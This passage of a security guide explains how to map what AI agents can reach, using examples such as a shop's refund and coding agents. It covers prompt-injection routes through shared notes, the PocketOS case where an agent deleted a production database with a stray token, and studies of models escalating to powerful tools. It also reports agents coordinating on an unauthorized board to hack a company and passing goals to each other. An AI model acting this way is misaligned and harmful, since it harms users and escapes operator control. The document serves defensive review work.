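- Find: a go-between forwards what someone else has written to it.

Two passive objects in a row block the flow of information because neither can pass it on. A linear-time test also exists for these rules.

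Checking rights and information separately can miss ways for an agent to obtain data. Bishop and Snyder construct a graph in which p cannot obtain the right to read q using only the rules for rights, and cannot obtain q's contents using only the rules for information. But one subject can grant p access to a mailbox, and another subject, which writes to that mailbox, can take the right to read q, so p can get q's contents through the mailbox. Bishop and Snyder prove that a program can still test for such mixed routes in linear time. If a company has one team audit its permissions and another audit its data flows, both teams could miss a leak of this kind.

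Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction for AI agents between a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. They would judge each tool call against both. For example, an agent may be allowed to read text from a stranger but not to make a payment because of it.

The refund agent's notes store works like Charlie's mailbox. The coding agent has no right to read tickets, but if it reads the shared notes, the refund agent can use them to pass it instructions or a customer's complaint. Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's tool for sending work to the coding agent. If the coding agent ignores the notes, the refund agent's reach falls from ten nodes to five. If it reads them, the refund agent can still reach all ten.

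Bishop and Snyder's analysis assumes that everyone cooperates, which they call prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggest two refinements, which Snyder also presents in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980). One assumes that the owners of the information refuse to help while everyone else cooperates. The other counts the subjects who must cooperate, since a large conspiracy is probably harder to assemble than a small one.

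The count is less reassuring for AI agents than for people, because text that deceives one model may well deceive the next. The shop's route to the database also needs very little cooperation after the coding agent makes its proposal, because the pipeline runs automatically.

### Harmless tools in combination

Security researchers studied dangerous combinations of acceptable parts long before AI agents existed. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) considers a network of computers, each accredited for the data and users it handles. An opponent may be able to pass data improperly through several of them without defeating any computer rated strong enough to be judged safe for that flow. For instance, one machine might leak top-secret data to a place meant for secret data, and another might then leak it to the public, even though neither machine alone connects top-secret data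 with the public.

If the classes of data form a single scale from least to most sensitive, the paper's algorithm can search for such routes in time of order CD² + LD for C computers, D classes and L links. The best previous method took time of order C³D. With 1,000 computers, four classes and 5,000 links, these expressions come to 36,000 and 4 billion respectively, although actual running times would also depend on constants that this notation leaves out.

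The best-known dangerous combination for AI agents is the lethal trifecta, named by the software developer Simon Willison in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Prompt injection can make an agent with all three collect the data and send it out. Each is common and useful, and removing any one of them prevents this particular attack. In a reach graph, disclosure is a node, and the edge leading to it requires all three.

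The refund agent has all three properties with only two tools. Tickets contain customers' private details and are written by strangers, and the email tool can send to any address. A reviewer who looks for three suspicious tools could miss this combination, so it is better to label each tool with every property it has. Labelling also takes less work than examining combinations. Sixty tools form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, but labelling them for three properties takes only 180 judgements.

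Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, turns a similar list into a design rule. Within a session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers harmful changes such as mistaken payments. The refund agent has all three properties, so the rule would require the shop to divide the agent's work or supervise it, for example by having a person approve its actions.

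The coding agent is a harder case because its proposals run on a machine that holds the deployment key. The agent processes text that may come from a ticket, and it can change the repository. If its own tools give it no access to private data or sensitive systems, it appears from those tools alone to have only two of the properties and so to satisfy the rule. The reviewer should therefore compute the agent's full reach, which includes the production database, and then apply the rule to that.

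Dividing work between agents raises the same problem. Suppose one agent reads tickets, another sends email, and both use the notes store. Each may look acceptable alone, but the notes can carry both a planted instruction and a customer's address from the first agent to the second. The division works better if the first agent can pass on only an order number and an amount, and a program checks the format. A deceived first agent could still choose the wrong order, but it couldn't send the second agent a paragraph of instructions.

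Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey look for such combinations while agents run. One matches patterns in a graph of the agents' interactions. Another records events in a graph and checks them against policies in Datalog, a language whose if-then rules are similar to the edges of a reach graph. These systems can enforce a rule that spans several calls only if the monitor observes all of those calls.

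### Automated checkers for cloud policies

Many edges come from access policies, in which a cloud customer states who may do what to which resource. These policies can contain wildcards, exceptions and explicit denials, so their combined effect is easy to misread.

An automated checker translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Suppose the shop wants to confirm that the pipeline's account can never delete a backup. The checker uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a request that the policy allows and that would let the account delete a backup. If the solver finds one, the shop has a concrete example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, whereas a tester can try only some of them. Engineers at Amazon Web Services described such a checker,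 Zelkova, in 2018.

This applies the comparison E ⊆ P from the discussion of authorization to the permissions in one policy. Suppose the policy lets the pipeline's account delete anything whose name starts with "shop-", and the backups are named "shop-backup". The checker would return a request to delete a backup as a counterexample. If the shop then added an explicit denial, the checker could prove that the policy allows no such request.

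The proof would still not cover indirect routes. If the pipeline's account can edit the policy, it can remove the denial and then delete the backups. If the build machine stores an administrator's password, code running there can use the administrator's account. The proof also assumes that the provider's software enforces the policy as the formula describes it. A checker can therefore give the reviewer reliable information about single edges, which the reach algorithm then combines with edges from other sources.

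### Too many edges or too few

No policy describes what a model will do with a message or which files a script will read, so the reviewer has to decide whether to err toward including or omitting edges of this kind.

If a graph contains every real edge, any node outside the computed set is truly out of reach, though extra edges can cause false alarms. Miller's bounds work similarly. Harrison and colleagues describe a similar one-sided test for the grammars of programming languages, in which a grammar that passes is certainly unambiguous, but one that fails may be unambiguous too. If a graph contains only demonstrated edges, every node in the computed set is within reach, but nodes outside it may also be reachable.

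Too many edges can make the map useless. If the reviewer draws an edge from "email recipients" to every system in the shop, the database counts as reachable even if the pipeline doesn't have the key, so the calculation shows no benefit from taking the key away. The shop might also respond to false alarms by withdrawing access that its agents need.

Missing edges are more dangerous for a safety claim than extra ones. If the reviewer doesn't know that the pipeline builds unmerged proposals, the calculation stops at seven nodes, and nothing in the result shows that it is incomplete. An engineer who investigates a false alarm will probably find the extra edge that caused it, but nobody has a reason to investigate when the result is clean.

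A practical compromise is to mark each edge as confirmed or not ruled out, then run the calculation once with only the confirmed edges and once with all of them. Suppose the shop has confirmed every edge up to the pipeline, but nobody has checked whether code under test can read the key. The first run gives eight nodes and the second gives ten. The two extra nodes are the key and the database, which the agent can reach only if code under test can read the key. An engineer can check this with a harmless test proposal that tries to read a dummy key stored in the same place.

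## Tools and credentials

Whether the refund agent can reach the database depends largely on which programs can read one key and what that key allows. A reviewer collects these facts in an inventory of tools and credentials, which supplies many of the edges for the reach calculation.

### What to record for each tool

The entry for a tool should begin with what its code does, which may differ from its description. For example, the shop's tool for reading tickets might also mark each one as read. If staff get reminders only about unread tickets, the agent could stop a reminder just by looking at a complaint.

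Even when a tool's description is honest, readers can disagree about how much privilege the tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,264 simulated tools as "read", "write" or "administer" from their names and descriptions, using a model to draft the labels. An independent rater checked 150 of the tools and disagreed with 27 of the labels. In 20 of those cases, the rater chose "administer" and the study had chosen "write". Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme, ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs a versioned definition that declares the permissions the tool needs. The signature shows who issued the definition, but somebody still has to check the code against it.

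The entry should also explain how a tool's arguments change its effect. A refund call can vary only in the order and the amount. A tool that runs commands accepts any text, so it can read a file, delete it or send it to another company. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes each requested operation by its tool, required privilege, resource, kind of side effect, purpose and task phase. By that standard, "run a command" covers many operations. A reviewer can't list every command, but can list the kinds of effect that the machine's files, network connections and credentials make possible.

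The remaining entries concern the credential. For the shop, they might look like this:

| What to record | Refund tool | Build pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does | Pays a refund, and refuses any call above €200 without approval | Assembles and tests every proposal |
| How arguments change the effect | The order and amount decide who gets how much | The proposed code decides what runs |
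| Whose credential it uses | The shop's payment account | The shop's deployment key |
| Where else the credential works | Payouts and account settings, unless the payment company restricts it | The production database and its backups |
| How long it lasts | Until someone replaces it | Until someone replaces it |
| Who can revoke it | The finance manager | The administrator of the hosting account |

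The pipeline has an entry although it isn't one of the agent's tools, because the agent can cause it to run.

Revoking a right that someone has passed on requires a rule for the grants that depend on it, as well as a name. Choi and colleagues distinguish two such rules. Under a cascading rule, when a person loses a right, the system also deletes the grants that depended on it. Under a persistent rule, the system deletes only the named grant, and the dependent grants stay on record and can take effect again. Suppose the shop suspends the engineer who gave the coding agent access to the repository, then reinstates him a month later. Under the persistent rule, the agent could regain its access without anybody deciding that it should.

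### Credentials outside the tool list

An agent can use credentials that don't appear in any of its tool descriptions. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which other programs started in the same environment, including commands the agent runs, may be able to read. Configuration files and old scripts also commonly contain keys, and an agent that can search files can find them.

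An agent may also get its rights from a person. If an engineer connects the coding agent to the repository through his own account, which can also change the pipeline's settings, everyone who sends work to the agent acts through his rights. This makes the agent a possible confused deputy. If the agent instead runs under the account of whoever invokes it, its rights vary by user, and the inventory should describe what it can do for the user with the most rights.

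### The PocketOS case

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is separate from production and meant for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. To do so, it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He writes that the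 company did not know the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it.

The agent then sent a single request, naming the operation volumeDelete and the volume's identifier, and nobody had to confirm it. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Crane says Railway kept in the same volume. The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

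When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway published the same one.

In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran at once with no way to undo it. The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer can narrow a project token to one environment.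 Users can also grant outside applications particular permissions through the login standard OAuth. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any limit on which operations they allow there. A token for staging alone would have protected production, but one for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's volume.

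The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups, making them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. He reports that Railway has recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also report the recovery. But Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past months' data. Its article follows Crane's account and doesn't mention Railway's recovery, so it was probably out of date rather than based on separate evidence.

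Railway then changed volume deletion through its programming interface to a soft delete, which keeps the data for 48 hours so that a customer can undo the deletion (*Undoable volume deletes*, 1 May 2026). Until then, only deletions through the website's dashboard worked that way, so the consequences of deleting a volume were very different depending on which interface was used.

Railway's documentation did disclose that deleting a volume through the programming interface is immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee quotes the documentation in reply and explains that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. A reviewer should have recorded deletion as "permanent" even though Railway later recovered PocketOS's data,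 because PocketOS could not have recovered it on its own.

### Which entry would have shown the path

A list of the agent's tools would have included something like "runs commands in staging", and a list of credentials by purpose would have included "Railway token, for custom domains". Both entries would have been true, but neither would have suggested that the agent could reach the production database.

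The entry for where else the credential works would have shown the route, but only if the inventory included the token. The token was in an unrelated file, so someone would first have had to search the agent's machine for every credential and then find out from the provider everything each one allowed. The reviewer would also have needed to check whether the same credential could delete the backups. Railway's documentation describes daily, weekly and monthly backups, but recording only the schedule would have made the data look safer than it was.

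Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface to tools, instead of a token stored on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use. The server issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. His conclusion that an agent therefore can't go rogue is true, at most, of an agent with no other route to Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's protections by sending its request straight to the API, and another agent could bypass the new server if it found an old token.

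### Rights that outlast the task

Railway describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired when the work on domains was finished, the token the agent found would not have worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority persistence" for cases where an agent keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction, and warns that this poses a different kind of risk from lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state, treats a stale token as a leak of authority and argues that authority should only narrow as work is passed along.

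Santos-Grueiro studies this problem within a single coding task. Lingering authority, in his sense, is temporary access that remains available to an agent after the subgoal that justified it has ended. His remedy is PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It works from a task contract, which lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end each temporary grant. In his main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second:

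1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues handles, references that work only for that file, that kind of access and that grant.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handles.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles before the model's next request.
5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses it.

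A grant ends only on an event from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a decision by an authenticated person. A statement from the model that it has finished or needs more time does not end or extend the grant.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reread the temporary file afterwards, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, an agent tried to write through an old handle. All six writes succeeded without withdrawal, and none succeeded under PORTICO.

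The results confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access, since a system that never withdraws a handle will accept it later. PORTICO withdraws only its own handles, so a token in a readable file remains usable through any route that PORTICO doesn't control. The inventory should therefore also record the token's own expiry date.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

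An agent's surplus rights matter more when it uses them readily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to privilege. The researchers counted a scenario against the agent if, within five turns, it used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

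Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures of ordinary tools had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its scores on general tests.

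The count used by Yang and colleagues leaves out many unnecessary escalations. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, its use of a powerful one is not counted, even though a second call to an ordinary tool would have succeeded. Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and counted every use of a powerful tool. For Kimi K2.5, the rate was 18.0% by the original count and 87.3% by theirs.

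They also tested two simple remedies. One added a label to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The other instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table gives percentages of scenarios for the five larger models.

| Model | Powerful tool used: no remedy | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed without a powerful tool: no remedy | Both |
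|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few scenarios because it usually stopped after three errors and reported them, which is a good outcome for security.

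The individual rates are rough. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found 55.9% and Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9% by the same count, and in the rerun that model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. There is stronger evidence that failures make models use powerful tools more often. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked and in 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. A company that tests its agent only with working tools could therefore miss most of this behaviour. The PocketOS agent also looked for a stronger credential after an error, although one incident can't show that the cause was the same.

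### Narrowing privileges for each task

Labels and instructions leave powerful tools available to the agent, but other systems restrict what it can use in a particular task. Progent, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, checks each tool call against policy conditions and requires approval before the policy can expand. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and keeps reusable credentials with an intermediary, so the agent cannot copy or reuse them. But such a system can choose only among the permissions a service offers, so if Railway had no token limited to domains, MiniScope could not have selected one.

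Santos-Grueiro found that narrowing an agent's access with PORTICO reduced the number of runs it completed. He used 37 coding tasks, many of which required files beyond those available at the start, and ran each five times. The agent completed 180 of 185 runs (97%) with a fixed list of allowed tools, 161 (87%) with PORTICO, and about 21% with a version of PORTICO that never granted anything extra. Every run with PORTICO stayed within its contract, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list.

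Withdrawing access reduced task completion more in a supplementary test that included real software projects. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro used the same contracts to restrict the agent and to score it, so a perfect compliance score doesn't show that the contracts were right. He did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

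The shop could issue the refund agent a separate payment credential for each ticket. The credential would work for only one order, cap total refunds at what the customer paid, and expire when the ticket closes. A thousand calls on one ticket could then refund no more than the price of that order. The agent couldn't fully resolve a legitimate complaint about two orders unless the shop gave it a way to request a second credential.

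## People and other agents as routes to an effect

A payment credential that works for only one order limits what the refund agent can do with its own tools, but not what people do after reading its messages. If the agent emails the warehouse to say that a parcel never arrived, a clerk may send another one, which the agent has no right to do itself. Like the build pipeline, people belong on the map because they have rights the agent lacks, and what the agent writes can affect how they use them. Other agents can have such rights too, and they may act within seconds.

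### Four roles a person can have

| Role | Example at the shop | What the reviewer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The supervisor decides on refunds above €200 | What she sees when she decides, and whether she can check it elsewhere |
| Reader who acts | A clerk sends a new parcel when the agent reports a loss | Everything the reader's job lets her do |
| Paid worker | A freelancer collects a returned item for a fee | How the agent could pay, and how much of the purpose the worker learns |
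| Outsider | A customer or a courier firm's employee answers the agent's email | What the outsider controls, and what she could lose |

One person can have several of these roles on different occasions. Outsiders need particular care because they have agreed to nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes the person who delegates work and the operator who supervises it from the people it affects, who may have done neither. An outsider can be a step towards a further effect and can also be the person harmed. For example, a customer who throws away a safe product because of a false recall notice has already lost the product, whatever she does next.

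### A supervisor who is both guard and route

A guard is a component that blocks an action or holds it until someone or something else decides. The supervisor is part of a guard because refunds above €200 wait for her decision.

Suppose the supervisor who approves refunds can also change the email address on a customer's account. A ticket requests a €300 refund, says the customer has lost access to his old email, and asks for the address to be updated first. The agent copies this into the free-text reason box on the approval form. The supervisor updates the address, looks at the order, and refuses the refund. The approval step has stopped the refund, and the log records the refusal, but the ticket came from a stranger, who can now reset the password on the customer's account.

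The reviewer should therefore draw the supervisor twice, once as a condition on the edge to large refunds and once as a node with edges to everything else she can change. The shop could narrow the route by replacing the free-text box with a list of standard reasons, but the agent could still email the supervisor.

Her approval also counts as an independent decision only if she consults something that the agent didn't write, so the payment system should show her the order directly. (How often approvers catch bad requests is a question about evidence, and a separate one.)

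### How persuasive a model can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that staff will handle an agent's messages about as well as they handle dubious requests from human strangers. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a model or a person. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

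| Who argued for the position | Number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The best human experts could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In comparisons within each experiment, coaching narrowed the AI's lead over the debaters from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

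The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the partner had made things up. These results suggest that a shop should cap the length of an agent's messages to staff and let staff check the facts in another system, though nobody tested this in a workplace. A cap would probably reduce the risk without removing it, since coached debaters are persuasive too.

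The remaining experiment measured actions by having participants decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new donation was detectable either. This fading matters less to a reviewer than to a political campaign, because a person only has to be convinced for a moment to delete a file.

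None of these figures can serve as a label on the edge from the refund agent to the supervisor. A 13-point shift in opinion does not mean a 13% chance that somebody does as asked. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most they could lose was £1. An employee has procedures to follow and colleagues to ask, but she may also be used to trusting messages from the shop's own systems and have a queue to clear. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, which the shop has not done, though an attacker might do so in a ticket. Still, the study undermines the argument that staff who have coped with human fraudsters will cope with a model.

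### People for hire

An agent can pay people to act for it instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software post paid tasks for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 of its listings that month, with a median price of $25 per worker. Of these, 99 came through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol rather than the website. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't show that agents were hiring on their own initiative. Workers couldn't tell whether an agent was hiring them either, because the platform's data described the poster as "human" in 300 of the listings, including all 99. They also saw only the task, not its purpose.

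*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the same market at the end of May. Of 779 task listings, 48.5% asked for physical action, such as going somewhere. Only 72, posted under 20 displayed names, were labelled as requests from an agent or bot, and those labels are unverified. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival markets were nearly empty. A route from software to physical action therefore exists, but there is little evidence of how much agents use it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains all the physical capabilities of a human. That is a fair upper bound, although a worker may refuse a task or do it badly.

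The refund agent has no account on such a market, but it can already pay people. It could email a customer and offer to refund her €150 order if she posts a glowing review or collects a parcel from a neighbour. The reviewer should draw this as one edge that requires both the email tool and the refund tool. A credential limited to one order wouldn't prevent it, because the credential allows the agent to refund that order.

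### Delegation to another agent

When an agent delegates, it can pass on a task, a credential or data. A credential lets the receiver use the sender's rights, and data lets it disclose information the sender had. Passing on only a task can extend the sender's authority the most, even though it looks like the most cautious choice, because the receiver carries out the task with its own rights. For example, the refund agent can influence a repository it can't open just by sending text to the coding agent.

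Authority should shrink each time one agent passes it to another, because the receiver usually needs only part of what the sender has and each extra agent gives an attacker another target to deceive. Some of the schemes that Zhou and Zhang survey use tokens that a holder can narrow, but not widen, before passing them on. In some of these schemes, a model sets the token's initial scope by matching it to the task, so the scope may still be too wide from the start.

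In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves a more general result about chains of delegation. Each participant in a chain has a scope that specifies which resources, types of action and classes of data are permitted, and which combinations of actions are prohibited. When one participant delegates to another, software outside the models computes the receiver's new scope. It keeps only the resources, actions and data that both the sender's scope and the receiver's role allow, and combines the prohibitions of both.

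There is also a budget. Every resource r has a number blast(r) between 0 and 1 for its contribution to possible harm. Each participant has a ceiling β and a running total c of what the chain has already used. The resources it can still affect are

BR(pᵢ) = {r in R(pᵢ) : blast(r) ≤ β(pᵢ) − c(pᵢ)},

and the theorem is that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) at every step. The proof is short. R can only lose members, the ceiling can only fall, and the receiver starts with at least the sender's running total, so the remaining budget can't rise.

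The receiver must inherit the sender's running total. Suppose the sender has a ceiling of 0.5 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.3. The receiver gets a ceiling of 0.4. If it inherits the 0.2 already used, it has 0.2 left. If its total restarts at zero, it has 0.4 left and can use a resource rated 0.35 that the sender could not.

The result also assumes that all participants use the same blast ratings and that no attacker controls the enforcing software. It guarantees only that the set never grows, so the set may stay the same size at every step. Because it compares each participant only with the one before it, it doesn't address what two agents can do together when both received work from the same sender.

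Muruaga tested his implementation on 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight steps. It gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This is evidence that the code matches the formal model, though he wrote both. No proof-checking program has verified the theorems. In a harsher test, he inserted the attacker's tool call into 609 combinations of task and attack, as if the attacker fully controlled the language model. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the category, to zero. It reduced the rate of unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

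Most of the protection against data theft came from the prohibited combinations rather than from the theorem about chains. When Muruaga removed a single prohibited pair in a separate benchmark, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The system also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points, even when he simulated a person granting approvals.

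Under this scheme, the coding agent would receive a scope without the code repository, because the refund agent's scope doesn't contain it, and could do no work. For the coding agent to work, the shop would have to add the repository to the refund agent's scope, which would at least record an influence that the refund agent already has.

Even then, the theorem wouldn't protect the database. The build pipeline acts with its own deployment key and is not a participant in the chain, so its commands need not pass through Muruaga's checks. The database's safety therefore depends on the blast rating given to the repository, and the theorem holds whatever that rating is. Someone who thinks of a proposal as harmless text might rate the repository 0.1, while someone who has run the reach calculation and knows that code under test can read the key would rate it near 1.

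### Routes that no delegation record shows

A delegation record covers work that one agent deliberately sends to another. Agents can also influence each other through any place where one writes and another reads, as the refund agent and the coding agent can through the shop's notes. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) analyzes the design of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, and describes how shared memory can carry malicious text from one agent's tool result into the other agents' context. This analysis does not report an incident.

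Disabling an agent's memory tool may not stop it from passing goals to later agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Men and colleagues, who gave agents misaligned goals through instructions. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, including one running on a different model. When the researchers disabled the dedicated memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

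Agents have also built such a channel outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 1,206 agents were on the board, all of which were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI named "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the patterns behind the incident. A delegation record would not have listed these exchanges, because nobody had assigned the agents to work together.

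On the map, each shared store should be a node, with an edge from everyone who can write to it and an edge to everyone who reads it. If twelve agents read and write the same notes, 24 edges represent 132 possible routes from one agent to another. Adding a thirteenth agent with read-only access adds one edge but twelve routes, which are easy to overlook when granting that access.

Summaries make these routes harder to trace. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases in which a summary transforms contaminated content and an agent later reuses it. For example, a customer might write in a ticket that a manager has promised a refund. If the agent summarizes this in the notes as "manager promised refund", the next reader can't tell that the claim came from a customer. The shop can reduce this problem by having a program, rather than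 the model, attach the source to each note. It should also record who may read the note. *Always-On Agents* gives the rule that writing something to a shared store must never silently widen its scope. A complaint that only the refund agent may read should therefore not become available to the coding agent just because it is in the notes.

### Where to stop

The refund agent can email anyone, so a map with every edge from the people who read its emails would include everything that any person controls, and would be useless for comparing designs. The reviewer therefore needs a rule for which of a person's edges to draw. Any such rule gives up the certainty of the worst-case calculation, so the safety case has to list the rule as an assumption.

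A rule that includes only foreseeable actions can miss attacks, because attackers look for actions that the reviewer failed to foresee. Foreseeable actions are those a person would take in the ordinary course of her work if she believed the message. The clerk's second parcel and the supervisor's change of address are foreseeable, but an engineer deleting the database because a customer asked him to is not. Splitting a job among several people also defeats the rule, because each worker may be doing something ordinary, such as photographing a building or asking when it closes.

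The reviewer could instead count independent decisions and stop after one or two. This extends the maximum completed effect, which stops before the first. But two people who rely on the same false message have not decided independently, and a single decision is a weak barrier if the agent can choose who makes it. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of agreeing to an odd request. An agent that asks one customer will probably fail, but if it asks 500 who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 99%. A decision that only the supervisor can make should therefore count for more than one that any customer can make.

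A time limit is easier to apply. The shop might include only effects that could occur within a day, assuming that staff would notice and stop anything slower. This assumption holds only if someone is looking. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. An agent can also read a note weeks after it was planted, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that sent it has changed its plan.

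For ordinary effects, a workable compromise is to trace foreseeable actions through one decision by a named person, and to treat a decision that anyone in a large group could make as no barrier. For the few effects that the shop could not survive, the reviewer also searches backward. Starting from the database, the reviewer lists everyone and everything able to delete it, then checks what each of them reads and who can write it. This list is much shorter than the list of people with email addresses. The backward search only covers effects the reviewer has already thought of, so it can't replace the forward search.

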